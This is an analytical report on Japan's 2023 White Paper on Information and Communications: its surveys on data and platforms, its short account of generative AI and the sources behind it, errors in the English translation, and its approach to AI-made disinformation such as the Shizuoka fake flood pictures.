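# Japan's 2023 White Paper on Information and Communications and its first account of generative AI

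## What the white paper is and what its 2023 theme means

The White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan is a government report on the country's networks, broadcasting, digital services and communications policy. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which is responsible for telecommunications, broadcasting and online information policy, has published it every year since 1973. The 51st edition, published in July 2023, was the first since the American company OpenAI released its conversational AI system, ChatGPT, in November 2022.

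The 2023 theme was the "resilient and sound data flow society". "Data flow society" translates データ流通社会, a phrase with no natural English equivalent. The ministry means a society in which data moves safely over networks and anyone can benefit from the services that use it. The ministry's own translations sometimes use "data distribution society" instead of "data flow society", and "robust" instead of "resilient".

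The white paper's formal Japanese title means "report on the current state of information and communications". The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications says the paper aims to introduce the state of the sector and related policy trends. The minister signed the preface, and the ministry's Economic Research Office, part of the ICT Strategy Policy Division, signed a short English digest, *Overview of the 2023 White Paper on Information and Communications* (2024).

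The white paper does not make law, and any legal duty it reports comes from a statute. When the ministry writes that some step "is necessary", it is stating its own policy, and the preface ends with a list of what it intends to do next. The ministry is one of the main actors in the field it describes, which matters when the text moves from figures to recommendations.

Part 1 is a special feature on the year's theme. The previous edition's feature looked back over the white paper's first fifty years (Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2022). Part 2 is the regular survey, with one chapter of market statistics and one on the ministry's policies. It covers, for example, the information and communications industry's share of Japan's economy (9.7% in 2021) and the spread of 5G coverage. The ministry's summary slides, *令和５年「情報通信に関する現状報告」* (2023), list Part 1 as about 50 pages and Part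 2 as about 200. The figure for Part 1 matches the English translation, but Part 1 is longer in the Japanese original, where Part 2 starts on page 72.

### From web pages to platforms

The feature opens with the history of Japan's networks because the ministry ties each change in how people used the internet to a change in their connections. In the late 1990s, households dialled in over their telephone lines. The connection was slow, the bill grew with use, and nobody could make a call while someone was online. Commercial ADSL arrived in 1999, cheaper rivals such as Yahoo! BB followed in 2001, and by 2008 fibre had more subscribers than DSL. A new generation of mobile networks arrived roughly every ten years, from the first in 1979 to 5G in 2020.

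Early in this period, people mostly read websites and sent email. Information flowed one way, from publisher to reader, and the ministry calls this stage Web 1.0. From around 2005, always-on, flat-rate connections made blogs, social networks and video sites practical, and smartphones spread them further. Readers became publishers too in this second stage, Web 2.0, a term the ministry credits Tim O'Reilly with introducing in 2005.

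All that two-way traffic passes through someone's service. A platform provider is a company running such a service, for example a search engine or social network, and the ministry's account of how a few of them came to hold so much data goes in steps:

- A network is worth more to each member as more people join, so large services attract users more easily than small ones.
- More users produce more data, which the company uses to improve the service and to sell advertising.
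- The better service and the extra revenue bring in still more users and data.
- Leaving costs money, effort and habit, especially where one company's services interlock, so people stay even when a rival is cheaper or better.

The ministry puts Google's and Facebook's combined 2022 advertising revenue at $338.1 billion, more than six times the whole Japanese advertising market. It also cites the Canadian firm Sandvine, which attributes 27.82% of mobile internet traffic to Facebook and 19.09% to Google. Sandvine's data exclude China and India, so these figures don't quite represent global shares.

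One worry is that a company that controls both the platform and the data can keep rivals out or impose poor terms on the businesses that sell through it. Another is that users cannot see what happens to their data. The ministry describes what governments had done about each. Japan's Act on Improving Transparency and Fairness of Digital Platforms, in force since February 2021, requires government-designated companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google, to disclose their terms and give notice of changes. Since June 2023, an amended Telecommunications Business Act has required certain operators that send information from a user's device to outside parties to notify the user, get consent or offer a way to opt out. The European Union went further with its Digital Markets Act, which forbids the largest platforms from favouring their own services and allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide sales.

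### What companies and consumers told the ministry

The ministry backs this part of the argument with surveys in Japan, the United States, Germany and China. In one, companies reported whether they used personal data, such as basic customer information. In another, consumers reported whether they felt anxious about giving personal data to platform providers. The consumer survey ran online in February 2023, with 1,000 respondents aged 20 or over in each country.

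| Country | Companies using personal data | Companies using it "actively" | Consumers anxious about giving data to platforms | Consumers "not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 52.8% | 20.2% | 58.4% | 18.2% |
| United States | 81.9% | 47.6% | 63.1% | 3.2% |
| Germany | 77.0% | 45.3% | 66.5% | 2.4% |
| China | 92.6% | 59.9% | 49.0% | 1.8% |

The ministry concludes that Japanese companies are catching up but still behind. The claim that they are behind looks right, and the gap is entirely in active use of personal data. In every country about a third of companies use such data "somewhat", but fewer companies in Japan use it actively.

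It is harder to establish that companies are catching up. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications compares the 52.8% of companies using personal data in 2023 with 25.2% in a fiscal 2019 survey, which looks like a doubling. But the chart in the ministry's slides shows that 62.8% of the earlier respondents answered "don't know", against 13.4% in 2023. Among companies that gave a definite answer, the share using personal data fell from about 68% to 61%. The apparent doubling may be due as much to who filled in the questionnaire as to any change in what companies did.

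The ministry also emphasizes different points when describing what holds Japanese companies back. In its opening summary it highlights the cost of collecting and managing data (28.2%) and the risk of incidents such as leaks (25.6%), but in the main text, using the same chart, it highlights not knowing what to do with the data (22.3%) and lacking the staff to handle it (23.9%). Both readings are fair, since cost and risk are the most common answers in Japan, while the other two are about twice as common there as in the United States or Germany. However, the two readings suggest different remedies.

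Among consumers who gave an opinion, about 71% in Japan felt anxious, against 68% in Germany, 65% in the United States and 50% in China. Japan appears less anxious than the United States or Germany in the chart because more Japanese respondents answered "not sure", so the chart is not evidence that the Japanese public is relaxed about platforms.

The countries differed more clearly in whether people knew that they were providing personal data when they used these services. Only 42.2% of Japanese respondents knew, compared with more than 86% in each of the other three countries. The 22.7% in Japan who said they did not use such services explain some of that gap, but not most of it. Asked what mattered to them when they provided data, 67.2% of Japanese respondents chose adequate security and 49.7% chose how the company would use the data.

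### The "new trends", and how many pages AI gets

After discussing platforms, the ministry turns to what it calls new trends, starting with Web3. Web3 means running online services on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep jointly. It directly addresses the problem the feature has just described, because people can deal with each other without a platform in the middle. In one of the paper's small examples, residents' groups and supporters in the Yamakoshi district of Niigata fund local projects by selling digital art of the area's ornamental carp, and buyers can help run the scheme. By September 2022, 996 people had bought the art. The ministry concedes that without an intermediary, it is unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong and whom a government should regulate.

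The white paper next covers metaverses, which are shared virtual spaces where people meet through avatars, and digital twins, which are virtual copies of real places or objects used to run simulations. Digital twins already had a practical use. Shizuoka Prefecture had scanned its terrain and buildings in three dimensions, and after a landslide hit the city of Atami in July 2021, it compared the scans with new drone measurements to work out the damage quickly. Metaverses were less established. About 60% of Japanese respondents had at least heard the word, but only 2.8% had ever used one. Even so, the ministry quotes a forecast that the world metaverse market would reach $936.57 billion by 2030, more than eight times the figure it quotes for generative AI, which is AI that produces text, images, code or other content.

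Generative AI is the last of the three. Like metaverses, it is only loosely connected to the argument, since neither addresses the concentration of data in a few companies. Both are in the chapter because they are new services that use data.

Page counts in the contents list of the Japanese original (Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2023) give a rough measure of emphasis. Generative AI has three pages (55 to 57), the same as Web3, while metaverses and digital twins have eight. The section on disinformation and related problems, which also mentions AI-made fakes, has fourteen. Part 2 adds a two-page section on AI markets and national policies and a short entry on the ministry's own AI research. The whole volume has more than 260 pages.

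Timing partly explains this, since the consumer survey went out less than three months after ChatGPT's release and the book was already being typeset in June. But the minister's preface gives generative AI far more prominence than the page count would suggest, mostly because of that spring's G7 meetings. In the next year's edition, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *令和6年版 情報通信白書* (2024), generative AI is central to one of two special features, according to the preface.

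### What "resilient" and "sound" cover

"Resilient" (強靱) refers to whether data gets through at all. The ministry lists ten recent outages, six of them in Japan. KDDI's mobile network failed in July 2022 through human error, and by the end of that year Rakuten Mobile, SoftBank and NTT Docomo had also had failures. Mistakes and faulty equipment caused these failures, not natural disasters.

The concentration of infrastructure in a few places adds to the risk. About 60% of Japan's data centres are in the Tokyo area, where demand is highest and maintenance staff are close by. Submarine cables carry about 99% of the country's international communications and come ashore mainly on the Boso and Shima peninsulas. Domestic submarine cables run mostly along the Pacific coast, with a gap on the Sea of Japan side. The 2011 earthquake damaged KDDI's cables in ten places and affected connections to at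 least ten countries. A large disaster around Tokyo could therefore disrupt communications nationwide.

The ministry puts supply chains under the same heading. Japan buys much of its communications equipment and many of its semiconductors from China and Taiwan, so a political crisis could cut off parts, and someone could hide malicious software in a device before it arrives.

"Sound" (健全) is a looser term that covers fair competition between companies that hold data, proper handling of personal data, and information that people can rely on. For the last, the ministry uses the phrase "sound information space", meaning an online environment that people can use with confidence. All three concern trust, but they are different problems, since a company can handle its users' data properly and still spread false stories.

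### Four lines of action

The feature closes with four lines of action.

- **Robust networks.** The ministry wants mobile carriers to let each other's customers roam onto their networks in an emergency, with satellites as a further backup. It plans more than ten regional data centres within about five years and a cable on the Sea of Japan side by the end of fiscal 2026. Under a 2022 economic security law, the government can also review important equipment before operators of core infrastructure install it.
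- **Beyond 5G.** This is the ministry's name for the next generation of networks, also called 6G, which it expects to need in the 2030s. The case rests on capacity, delay and electricity. A University of Tokyo researcher, Manabu Tsukada, told the ministry that shared events in a metaverse need delays under 150 milliseconds, and games under 20. Networks that carry signals as light all the way through should use much less power.
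- **International rules.** For metaverses this means technical standards, so that a user can carry an avatar from one company's world to another. For AI it means working with other countries through the G7, including the new Hiroshima AI Process.
- **A sound information space.** The ministry wants people of all ages, and not only the young, to learn how digital services work and how to use AI properly. It asks platform providers to act voluntarily against false information, with due regard for freedom of expression, while the government monitors what they do.

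These commitments are not equally firm. Judging by this edition, "resilient" was much closer to a worked-out programme than "sound". The first commitment has dates and public money behind it, and by June 2022 the ministry had already approved subsidies for seven regional data centre projects. The fourth depends on companies choosing to cooperate, and the ministry admits that it has no "magic solution". It names the competition for users' attention as one cause of the trouble but offers no remedy for it.

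The white paper's evidence varies in quality. Surveys by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications supply the figures on attitudes and company behaviour, which are useful if read alongside the share of "don't know" answers. The reference list also includes commercial sources such as Statista, Ericsson and Sandvine for traffic and market size, and reports from public bodies like the Japan External Trade Organization. Commercial forecasts for 2030 are the weakest material in the book. The list of outages comes from the companies' own announcements, and several of the examples of fakes come from news and company websites, so these collections of cases cannot show how common such events are. For international rules, the ministry relies on G7 declarations, which the governments wrote themselves and which are a good record of what they agreed to.

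## What it said about ChatGPT and generative AI, and from what sources

The ministry spends about half of its three pages on what generative AI is and how large its market might become. The other half covers the problems people had raised and what governments were doing about them. The ministry worked mostly from company announcements, two commercial forecasts and regulators' websites, and none of the figures comes from its own surveys.

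### From GPT-3 to Ernie Bot

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications begins with analytical AI, which was already in wide use. Analytical AI finds patterns in large amounts of data, and the ministry's examples are spotting early signs of equipment failure, detecting fraud and spam, making forecasts and choosing which video to show someone next. Generative AI creates new material, which the ministry says people had traditionally been better at.

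This distinction is about how AI is used, since the same language model can sort spam or write an email. The ministry gives the size of one language model but doesn't explain how such models work.

That model is GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020. It has 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, running on a later version called GPT-3.5. In March 2023, OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft said it was putting AI based on GPT-4 into its Bing search engine and Edge browser, Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public, and the Chinese search company Baidu launched Ernie Bot.

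The only Japanese language model in this history is HyperCLOVA, which the messaging company LINE developed with Naver of South Korea. It could write and summarise Japanese text but had no chat interface. In April 2023, Works Mobile Japan took over LINE's AI business and began considering how to use HyperCLOVA in its own workplace software.

In discussing image generators, the ministry focuses mainly on who could use them. These programs, which turn a written description into a picture, needed a powerful computer when they appeared in 2022. Volunteers then built versions that ran on websites, so anyone could make a picture by typing. The ministry also mentions AI that writes program code or composes music.

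### A forecast with a language model as co-author

The ministry cites a September 2022 forecast by "SEQUOIA and GPT-3", in which generative AI spreads first through text, then code, then images, and finally video, 3D and games. GPT-3 is the language model that the ministry had introduced a page earlier, so the white paper appears to cite an AI model as an author.

The white paper credits GPT-3 as an author of one of its sources, *Generative AI*, an article by the American venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. The credit is accurate, but it omits the two human authors, Sonya Huang and Pat Grady, who are partners at Sequoia. A Chinese translation, *AI创作,一门万亿美元的大生意?* (2022), names all three. According to a postscript in the article, the firm wrote it with GPT-3, which helped the human writers get past writer's block, suggested uses for the technology and produced "entire sentences and paragraphs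 of text".

The ministry also omitted Sequoia Capital's caveat about the forecast. Sequoia introduces the forecast, a chart in its article, by saying that everything from 2025 onward "is just a guess", but the white paper presents it as a prediction reaching into the 2030s. The ministry also doesn't mention that Sequoia had a financial interest in the subject. The firm says in the article that it had already invested in generative AI companies, and it closes by inviting founders to get in touch.

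The ministry probably took more from Sequoia's article than it acknowledges. The article opens with machines that detect fraud and spam, estimate delivery times and predict which TikTok video to show next. It calls this "Analytical AI" and contrasts it with creative work, which people had done better than machines. The ministry makes the same contrast with nearly the same examples, and leaves the words "Analytical AI" in English in the Japanese text. It gives no footnote for this passage and cites Sequoia only for the forecast. If the article is the source, the ministry's definition of generative AI may also be based partly on text written by GPT-3, although nobody outside Sequoia can tell which sentences the model wrote.

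### The 14 trillion yen market

The only chart in the three pages is a market forecast, which shows the world market for generative AI growing from 1.2 trillion yen in 2022 to 14.2 trillion yen in 2030. The ministry adds that North America had the largest share, 40.2%, in 2021.

The white paper's forecast that the generative AI market will grow from 1.2 to 14.2 trillion yen in eight years comes from Grand View Research, a company that sells market research reports. *Generative AI Market to be Worth $109.37 Billion by 2030* (2023) is the press release for one of those reports, and the ministry converted its figures at about 130 yen to the dollar. The release gives a growth rate of 34.6% a year, but the ministry prints 35.6%, which is the release's rate for Asia Pacific. The ministry may have copied the wrong line, or it may have used a different version of the report, since the forecast works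 out to about 36% a year.

The larger problem is what Grand View counted as generative AI. The release came out in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT, and its list of ten key companies includes Google, Microsoft, IBM and several makers of synthetic video, but not OpenAI. One of its examples of work in the field is Tesla training neural networks to detect objects, which is analytical AI by the ministry's definition. It also lists Google's purchase of a cybersecurity firm among its key findings.

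Later estimates for 2030 range from close to the original figure to well above it:

| Forecast | What it covers | Recent size | Size in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand View Research, January 2023 | Software and services | about $25 billion in 2025 (implied) | $109 billion |
| Grand View Research, later report | Software and services | $22 billion in 2025 | about $116 billion (implied) |
| ABI Research, July 2024 | Software | $28 billion in 2024 | over $176 billion |

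Grand View Research's *Generative AI Market Size, Share & Trends Analysis Report* forecasts a market of $324.68 billion in 2033, and its growth rate of 40.8% a year implies about $116 billion in 2030. This is close to the white paper's figure, but the match only shows that Grand View has been consistent. ABI Research's *Generative AI Software Market Size* (2024) has a forecast for 2030 about 60% higher than the one the ministry used, even though it covers only software. ABI's figure for 2024 is also larger than Grand View's for 2025. Because the two firms disagree even on the market's current size, a reader can conclude little from a single forecast for 2030 except that both expect fast growth.

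### Confidential data, accuracy and artists

The ministry names the first three problems in one sentence: the handling of confidential information, the protection of personal data, and the accuracy of answers. It doesn't explain how any of them arises.

The explanation came a year later, in the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Issues and Current Responses to Digital Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the next edition. Personal or confidential information that people type into a chatbot can leak through its answers. Generative AI also sometimes produces convincing but false statements, known as hallucinations. Developers have found no way to prevent these completely, so the ministry advises users to check answers against other sources.

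The 2023 edition says more about fake pictures, such as the AI-made images of flooding in Shizuoka in September 2022, and about copyright, for which it gives two cases.

In January 2023, several artists filed suit in San Francisco against Stability AI and Midjourney, which make image generators, and DeviantArt, which runs an online art community. They argued that the companies had infringed the rights of millions of artists by copying protected works and generating images in artists' styles. They asked for damages and a court order to stop the infringement. The ministry reports only the artists' allegations.

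In the other case, from Japan, a company called Radius5 released mimic, a service that learned from a set of illustrations and then produced new images with the same characteristics. Many people objected that others could misuse it, and the company responded by stopping the service after one day. The ministry mentions no involvement by a court or regulator.

The two cases raise somewhat different questions. In its 2024 edition, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications separates these questions, saying that developers may infringe someone's rights when they copy works to train a model, and that users may do so when they generate and publish something too similar to an existing work. The San Francisco artists complained about both the copying and the results. The worry about mimic was easier to grasp because a user could take one illustrator's drawings and produce more in the same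 style.

The ministry's own one-sentence recommendation says that companies have terms of use but need to work harder to make sure users know what these contain, and that users need to behave more ethically. This fits some misuse, such as posting a fake flood picture, because the user chooses to do it. It doesn't help with false answers or the copying of artists' work for training, because those depend on how a company builds its system.

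### What other governments had done

The ministry then lists five foreign responses, all from the spring of 2023.

- **Italy.** In March the data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT. It found that OpenAI had not given people enough information about the use of their data, doubted that there was a legal basis for collecting and processing so much personal data to train the system, and objected that nothing checked users' ages.
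- **United Kingdom.** In April the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, published eight points for organisations that develop or use generative AI with personal data. They include establishing a legal basis, accepting the duties of a data controller and assessing the risks.
- **United States, consultation.** The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, asked for public comments on how to audit, assess and certify AI systems.
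- **United States, White House.** In May the Biden administration announced investment in research on responsible AI, evaluations of companies' generative AI systems and guidance on the federal government's own use of AI. It also stressed that companies are responsible for checking that their products are safe before releasing them.
- **European Union.** The EU decided to set up a task force on privacy concerns about ChatGPT.

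Only Italy had stopped a generative AI service. The other governments were asking questions, giving advice or promising to investigate, as one would expect a few months after a new product appears.

Three of the five responses concern personal data, probably because Europe already had data protection law and regulators who could enforce it. None of the five is mainly about copyright or fake images, the problems the ministry gives the most space. This part includes the Italian regulator's view of ChatGPT but no Japanese regulator's view, and mentions Japan only as the host of that spring's G7 meetings.

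### Where the English translation goes wrong

Readers outside Japan are likely to rely on the official English edition, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan*, which is unreliable on these legal points.

| Subject | Meaning of the Japanese text | English edition |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's ban | The regulator doubted that there was a legal basis for the data collection | The company "had a legal obligation to justify" the collection |
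| UK regulator | Information Commissioner's Office | "Information provided by the Commissioner's Office" |
| White House announcement | Investment in research, evaluation of systems, and guidance on federal use | "Guidelines" for all three |
| Safety checks in the US | Before companies deploy or release a product | Before "developing and releasing" it |
| Artists' lawsuit | Against the developers, with three named | Against "two companies", with three named |

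The Italian error matters most because the regulator questioned whether OpenAI was allowed to collect the data at all, while the English text describes a duty to provide a justification, which sounds like a matter of paperwork. The change from "deploy" to "develop" is also serious, because a company that must prove a product safe before developing it faces a far stricter rule than the one the White House described.

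The translation's mistake over the British regulator's name is odder, because the Japanese edition gives the name in English in a footnote.

### AI in the rest of the volume

The July 2023 white paper has no survey figures on the use of ChatGPT or other generative AI. The ministry did survey people in four countries about metaverses, and found that few Japanese respondents had used one. The survey on digital services in Part 2 covers social media, shopping, maps, video, online banking and other services, but not chatbots or image generators.

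Part 2 has figures on AI in general that show Japan's position when ChatGPT arrived. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications cites Stanford University's count of AI companies that received their first funding in 2022: 542 in the United States, 160 in China and 32 in Japan, which came tenth. In a ranking of countries by published AI research, Japan had stayed in the top ten but was slipping each year. Only 21.2% of Japanese companies employed specialists in AI or data analysis, compared with more than 60% in the United States, Germany and China.

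Local government looks more advanced. By fiscal 2021, before ChatGPT existed, every prefecture and 35% of municipalities outside the largest cities had introduced some form of AI. They mostly used it to recognise speech, read printed or handwritten characters and run chatbots.

In Part 2, the ministry reports that world AI sales grew by 78.4% in 2022, to 18.7 trillion yen. Its chart, in dollars, shows a rise of about 48%, from $96 billion to $142 billion. The yen fell sharply against the dollar that year, which probably explains the difference.

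The entry on the ministry's own research is about translation. The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a research body that works with the ministry, had built software that translated among 17 languages well enough for practical use, and companies had turned it into more than 30 services. The next goal was simultaneous interpretation in time for the 2025 Osaka Expo. The entry has two sentences on generative AI, and one describes it as showing signs of "revolutionizing a wide range of industries".

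Neither the three pages nor these AI sections discuss loss of control, the concern that people might become unable to direct or stop a very capable AI system. They also don't cover biased answers, or jobs beyond the effect on artists and other creators. Some of these omissions are understandable in a report on communications policy, but the list of risks is short for a ministry that was promising, in the same volume, to help write international rules for generative AI.

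### What later editions added

The 2024 edition has a much longer list, a table of 15 risks reproduced from guidelines for businesses that the ministry had issued with the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry that April. Eight of them apply to AI in general, including discrimination, opaque decisions, attacks that corrupt a system's training data, and energy use. The other seven had become more visible with generative AI, including fraud, leaks, hallucinations, copyright and the repetition of existing prejudice. The table covers all the problems from 2023 but, like the 2023 edition, omits loss of control and unemployment.

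The guidelines add that these risks alone are no reason to hold AI back. They encourage companies to weigh the risks against the benefits, then actively develop and use AI.

The English edition again has errors. In the table's row on harm to life, health and property, the Japanese example is a self-driving car that causes an accident after its AI makes a bad decision. The English edition replaces this with a sentence about corrupted training data, which belongs in a different row.

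Copyright coverage also grew. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications describes a suit that programmers filed in November 2022 over GitHub Copilot, a tool that writes code, and reports both the claim and the defendants' denial. It adds suits by three American writers against OpenAI and Meta, and by the New York Times against OpenAI and Microsoft. This account omits the San Francisco artists, so it does not tell readers of the 2023 edition what happened to their case.

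The ministry could also report remedies that did not rely on users behaving better. Microsoft had promised to take responsibility if customers faced copyright claims over Copilot's output, Adobe had trained an image generator on pictures that it said raised no copyright problems, and news organisations were blocking OpenAI's data-collecting software from their websites. In March 2024 a Japanese government subcommittee published its views on how copyright applies to AI.

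The later white paper gives several pages to Japan's own language models, of which the earlier one had mentioned only HyperCLOVA. In July 2023, the month the earlier paper came out, NICT announced a model with 40 billion parameters, trained on Japanese web text. The ministry acknowledges that it did not perform at ChatGPT's level. The telecommunications company NTT instead built tsuzumi, a small model that is cheaper to train and adapt. It comes in sizes from 600 million to 7 billion parameters, which the English edition misprints as "6 to 7 billion". The ministry argues for domestic models because outsiders cannot see how foreign companies build theirs, and so cannot rule out leaks or the infringement of someone's rights.

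Later editions also included survey data on generative AI use, which the 2023 edition lacked. In the 2025 edition, the ministry reported that 26.7% of people in Japan had used generative AI, up from 9.1% a year before.

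## The surveys and incidents behind its concern about disinformation

Disinformation is false information spread deliberately, while misinformation is spread without intent to deceive. The ministry usually treats the two together. It puts much of the blame on how platforms make money, and presents AI as worsening an existing problem.

### How attention pays for false stories

People have access to far more information than they have time to read, so their attention is scarce and companies compete for it. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications calls this the attention economy. Platform providers use their data to predict what each user will respond to most strongly. Anyone who wants clicks therefore has a reason to write a more extreme headline or publish a guess as fact.

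The ministry gives two examples of people who spread disinformation for money. During the 2016 US presidential election, students in North Macedonia spread large amounts of false news to earn advertising revenue. In Japan, the creator of a xenophobic website that posed as a news site told an interviewer that the site was meant to earn income.

Two other effects are filter bubbles and echo chambers. People tend to look for and believe things that fit their existing views, a habit called confirmation bias. Platforms choose items partly based on a user's past clicks, so the user may end up in a filter bubble, seeing less and less that conflicts with those views. An echo chamber forms when people with similar opinions gather online, hear those opinions repeated and become surer of them. The ministry warns that both can push groups towards extremes and endanger democracy.

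The evidence for online bubbles is weaker than the evidence for the money. The ministry relies on two Japanese academics, Fujio Toriumi and Tatsuhiko Yamamoto, and on a 2001 argument by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, published before Facebook or Twitter existed. It cites no measurement of how narrow Japanese users' feeds are.

In the white paper's closing chapter, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications says that generative AI now lets anyone easily produce false text and pictures, and that people regularly meet material they cannot judge by eye. If that is right, AI adds to the supply of fakes in a market that already rewarded them.

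### What people said they saw and knew

In a ministry survey from early 2022, about 30% of people in Japan said they came across disinformation at least once a week. More than half had seen it on social media, and television came second.

These answers include only what respondents thought was false. They leave out false stories that people believed and may include accurate broadcasts that people distrusted, so the 30% reflects suspicion as much as exposure to false information.

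The ministry's February 2023 online survey of 1,000 people in each of four countries also asked whether they knew how platforms choose what to show them.

| Share who said they were aware that | Japan | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results and social media are personalised | 44.7% | 87.7% | 80.9% | 86.4% |
| Recommendations may be what the provider wants them to see | 38.1% | 72.7% | 65.5% | 75.7% |
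| Feeds tend to show views close to their own | 38.1% | 77.6% | 71.1% | 79.9% |

Japan is far behind on all three questions, although about a third of Japanese respondents chose the middle answer, "neither", and fewer than 30% said they were unaware on any one question. If we leave out the middle answers, awareness of personalisation rises to about 65% in Japan, against 93% to 95% elsewhere, so the gap is smaller but still large. Some of it may come from differences in how readily people claim to know things, since anyone asked whether they knew that feeds are personalised learns it from the question.

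Japanese respondents were also less likely than the others to compare several sources when they wanted the latest news. Within Japan, older people were more likely to compare sources, but people over 50 were less likely to know that feeds favour views like their own.

In a survey the ministry ran in six countries in early 2022, only 46.5% of Japanese respondents had heard of fact-checking (verifying claims and publishing the result), compared with more than 70% in each of the other five countries. The ministry says newspapers and broadcasters work better in Japan than in many countries, so the public had felt less need for separate fact-checkers.

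The case for teaching people to spot false stories rests mainly on a study by the Center for Global Communications at the International University of Japan. The study examined false claims about COVID-19 vaccines. Each extra point on its media literacy scale was associated with a 12% greater likelihood of recognising a false claim and a 9% lower likelihood of spreading one. For information literacy, scored separately, the figures were only 1.8% and 2%.

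The ministry's chart labels these results "effects" but also describes them as correlations, which is safer. People who score well on media literacy may also be better educated or more interested in the news. The study gives a reason to try media literacy lessons, but it doesn't show that raising someone's score by a point through lessons would make them 12% better at spotting falsehoods.

None of this shows that AI had increased people's exposure to false information. The ministry's only evidence about AI was a list of incidents. The disinformation survey and the vaccine study both came before easy-to-use image generators and ChatGPT. The February 2023 survey came after them, but the questions the ministry reports from it are about how feeds work, not AI-made fakes.

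### Eight "deepfake" cases

A deepfake is an image, video or recording that AI has generated or altered to look or sound real. The ministry compiled its eight recent cases from "various websites".

| Year and place | Case | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, US | Police arrested a mother for allegedly faking obscene images of her daughter's cheerleading teammates | The deepfake claim later collapsed |
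| 2021, Europe | Members of parliament held video calls with a supposed deepfake | The callers denied using one |
| 2022, global | A video showed President Zelensky talking about surrender to Russia | A fake about a war in progress |
| 2022, Japan | A Twitter user posted invented pictures of floods in Shizuoka | The only Japanese case |
| 2022, US | The image generator NovelAI trained on pictures that may have infringed copyright | Not a deepfake |
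| 2022, UK | Someone made pornographic videos of women who campaigned against such videos | Abuse of individuals, not false news |
| 2023, US | A video showed President Biden announcing a world war | The maker said it was AI, but many people shared it without saying so |
| 2023, US | The founder of the investigative group Bellingcat made pictures of Donald Trump's arrest | They spread widely on Twitter |

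Two of the eight incidents were already doubtful when the ministry published the list. Pennsylvania prosecutors conceded in 2021 that they could not prove the video at the centre of the cheerleader case was fake. The European politicians thought they were talking to Leonid Volkov, an aide to the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, but the calls came from two Russian pranksters, who told The Verge, a technology news site, that they had used make-up. The ministry writes "allegedly" about the mother but presents the video calls as fact.

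The remaining five cases of AI fakery show that such fakes existed and could spread, but not how common they were. The two weak cases also show that people can mistake something real for a deepfake, a separate problem that the ministry doesn't discuss.

### The Shizuoka floods

In September 2022, Typhoon Talas caused serious flooding in Japan's Shizuoka Prefecture. On 26 September, a Twitter user posted several fake pictures of flooded houses, describing them as drone photographs and calling the scene "too miserable". The user had made them in under a minute by typing "flood damage" and "Shizuoka" into Stable Diffusion, an image generator.

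Many people believed the pictures were real. According to the Taiwan FactCheck Center's *靜岡假水災照片的警示*, the user admitted under the same post about twelve hours later that AI had made them, apologised to flood victims and expressed surprise at how easily the pictures had spread. They kept circulating after the apology.

The Japan Fact-check Center, a new organisation that the ministry also mentions, found odd reflections, lines that made no sense, and streets without cars or utility poles in the pictures. It then typed similar words into Stable Diffusion and got similar pictures. The prefecture told the fact-checkers that some areas had flooded, but the water had not submerged whole villages and had already receded.

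This fits only part of the ministry's explanation. The user doesn't seem to have wanted advertising money, and a filter bubble had little to do with it. People shared the pictures because a disaster was happening and the pictures looked plausible. The fact-checkers' method soon stopped working because it depended on mistakes that better image generators no longer made.

### What the ministry proposed

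The ministry favoured a voluntary approach in which platforms would assess the risks on their own services, set policies on disinformation and explain how they applied them, while the government monitored the results. In a May 2023 summary of companies' existing measures, it reported that Yahoo Japan put corrections of false rumours in the most visible places on its news service, and that LINE had strengthened its removal of posts from open chat groups and added pop-up warnings.

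The White Paper also called for more fact-checking and for lessons for people of all ages. Until then, Japan had mainly taught young people, and the lessons had focused on avoiding trouble online. Many of the courses the ministry lists came from Google, Meta, LINE, Yahoo and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. These companies know their services well, but they are unlikely to teach that their own business model is the problem.

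The ministry describes tools that detect fakes and a system that identifies publishers. Japan's National Institute of Informatics had built SYNTHETIQ VISION, which judges whether AI has faked a face in a video and can still work when compression lowers the picture quality. A company announced a commercial service based on it in January 2023. But a face detector would not have helped with the Shizuoka pictures, because they showed houses and water.

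Originator Profile has a third party verify the identity of a website's publisher or advertiser, and the reader's browser displays the verified details. It can expose a site that pretends to be a newspaper, but it does not verify whether a genuine newspaper's story is correct. For a picture posted by an anonymous user, it does little more than show that nobody has vouched for it. The technology was still being tested, with 20 companies and organisations taking part by March 2023. In August 2023, The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Japan eyes tech solutions to combat AI-generated misinformation* reported that draft government proposals named Originator Profile as an example of measures that "are not 100% effective, but are effective".

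### Voluntary action or legal duties

The ministry briefly cites freedom of expression as its reason for preferring voluntary action. The argument is serious because much false information is legal, and a government that could order its removal would be deciding what is true, sometimes about itself. Companies that face fines may also delete lawful posts to be safe. Yoshimasa Hayashi, then the minister, made a similar point in September 2026, when he told the business magazine Toyo Keizai that the government cannot step in and declare something to be misinformation.

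The argument against relying on voluntary action follows from the ministry's own account of the attention economy. If extreme content earns money, companies that act voluntarily give up some of that money, while their competitors may not. At a UN internet forum in October 2023, the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa said that voluntary efforts between 2016 and 2018 had failed, according to an AI-generated summary in Digital Watch's *High Level Leaders Session 2* (2023). At the same event, Yamamoto, whose work the ministry relies on and who chaired its digital literacy panel, called for international law to control the power of platform companies.

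The European Union's Digital Services Act, which the ministry describes in some detail, avoids part of this dispute. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to freedom of expression. The platforms must also offer at least one way of recommending content that doesn't use a profile of the user. A company can meet these duties without any official ruling that a particular post is false. Fines can reach 6% of the previous year's revenue.

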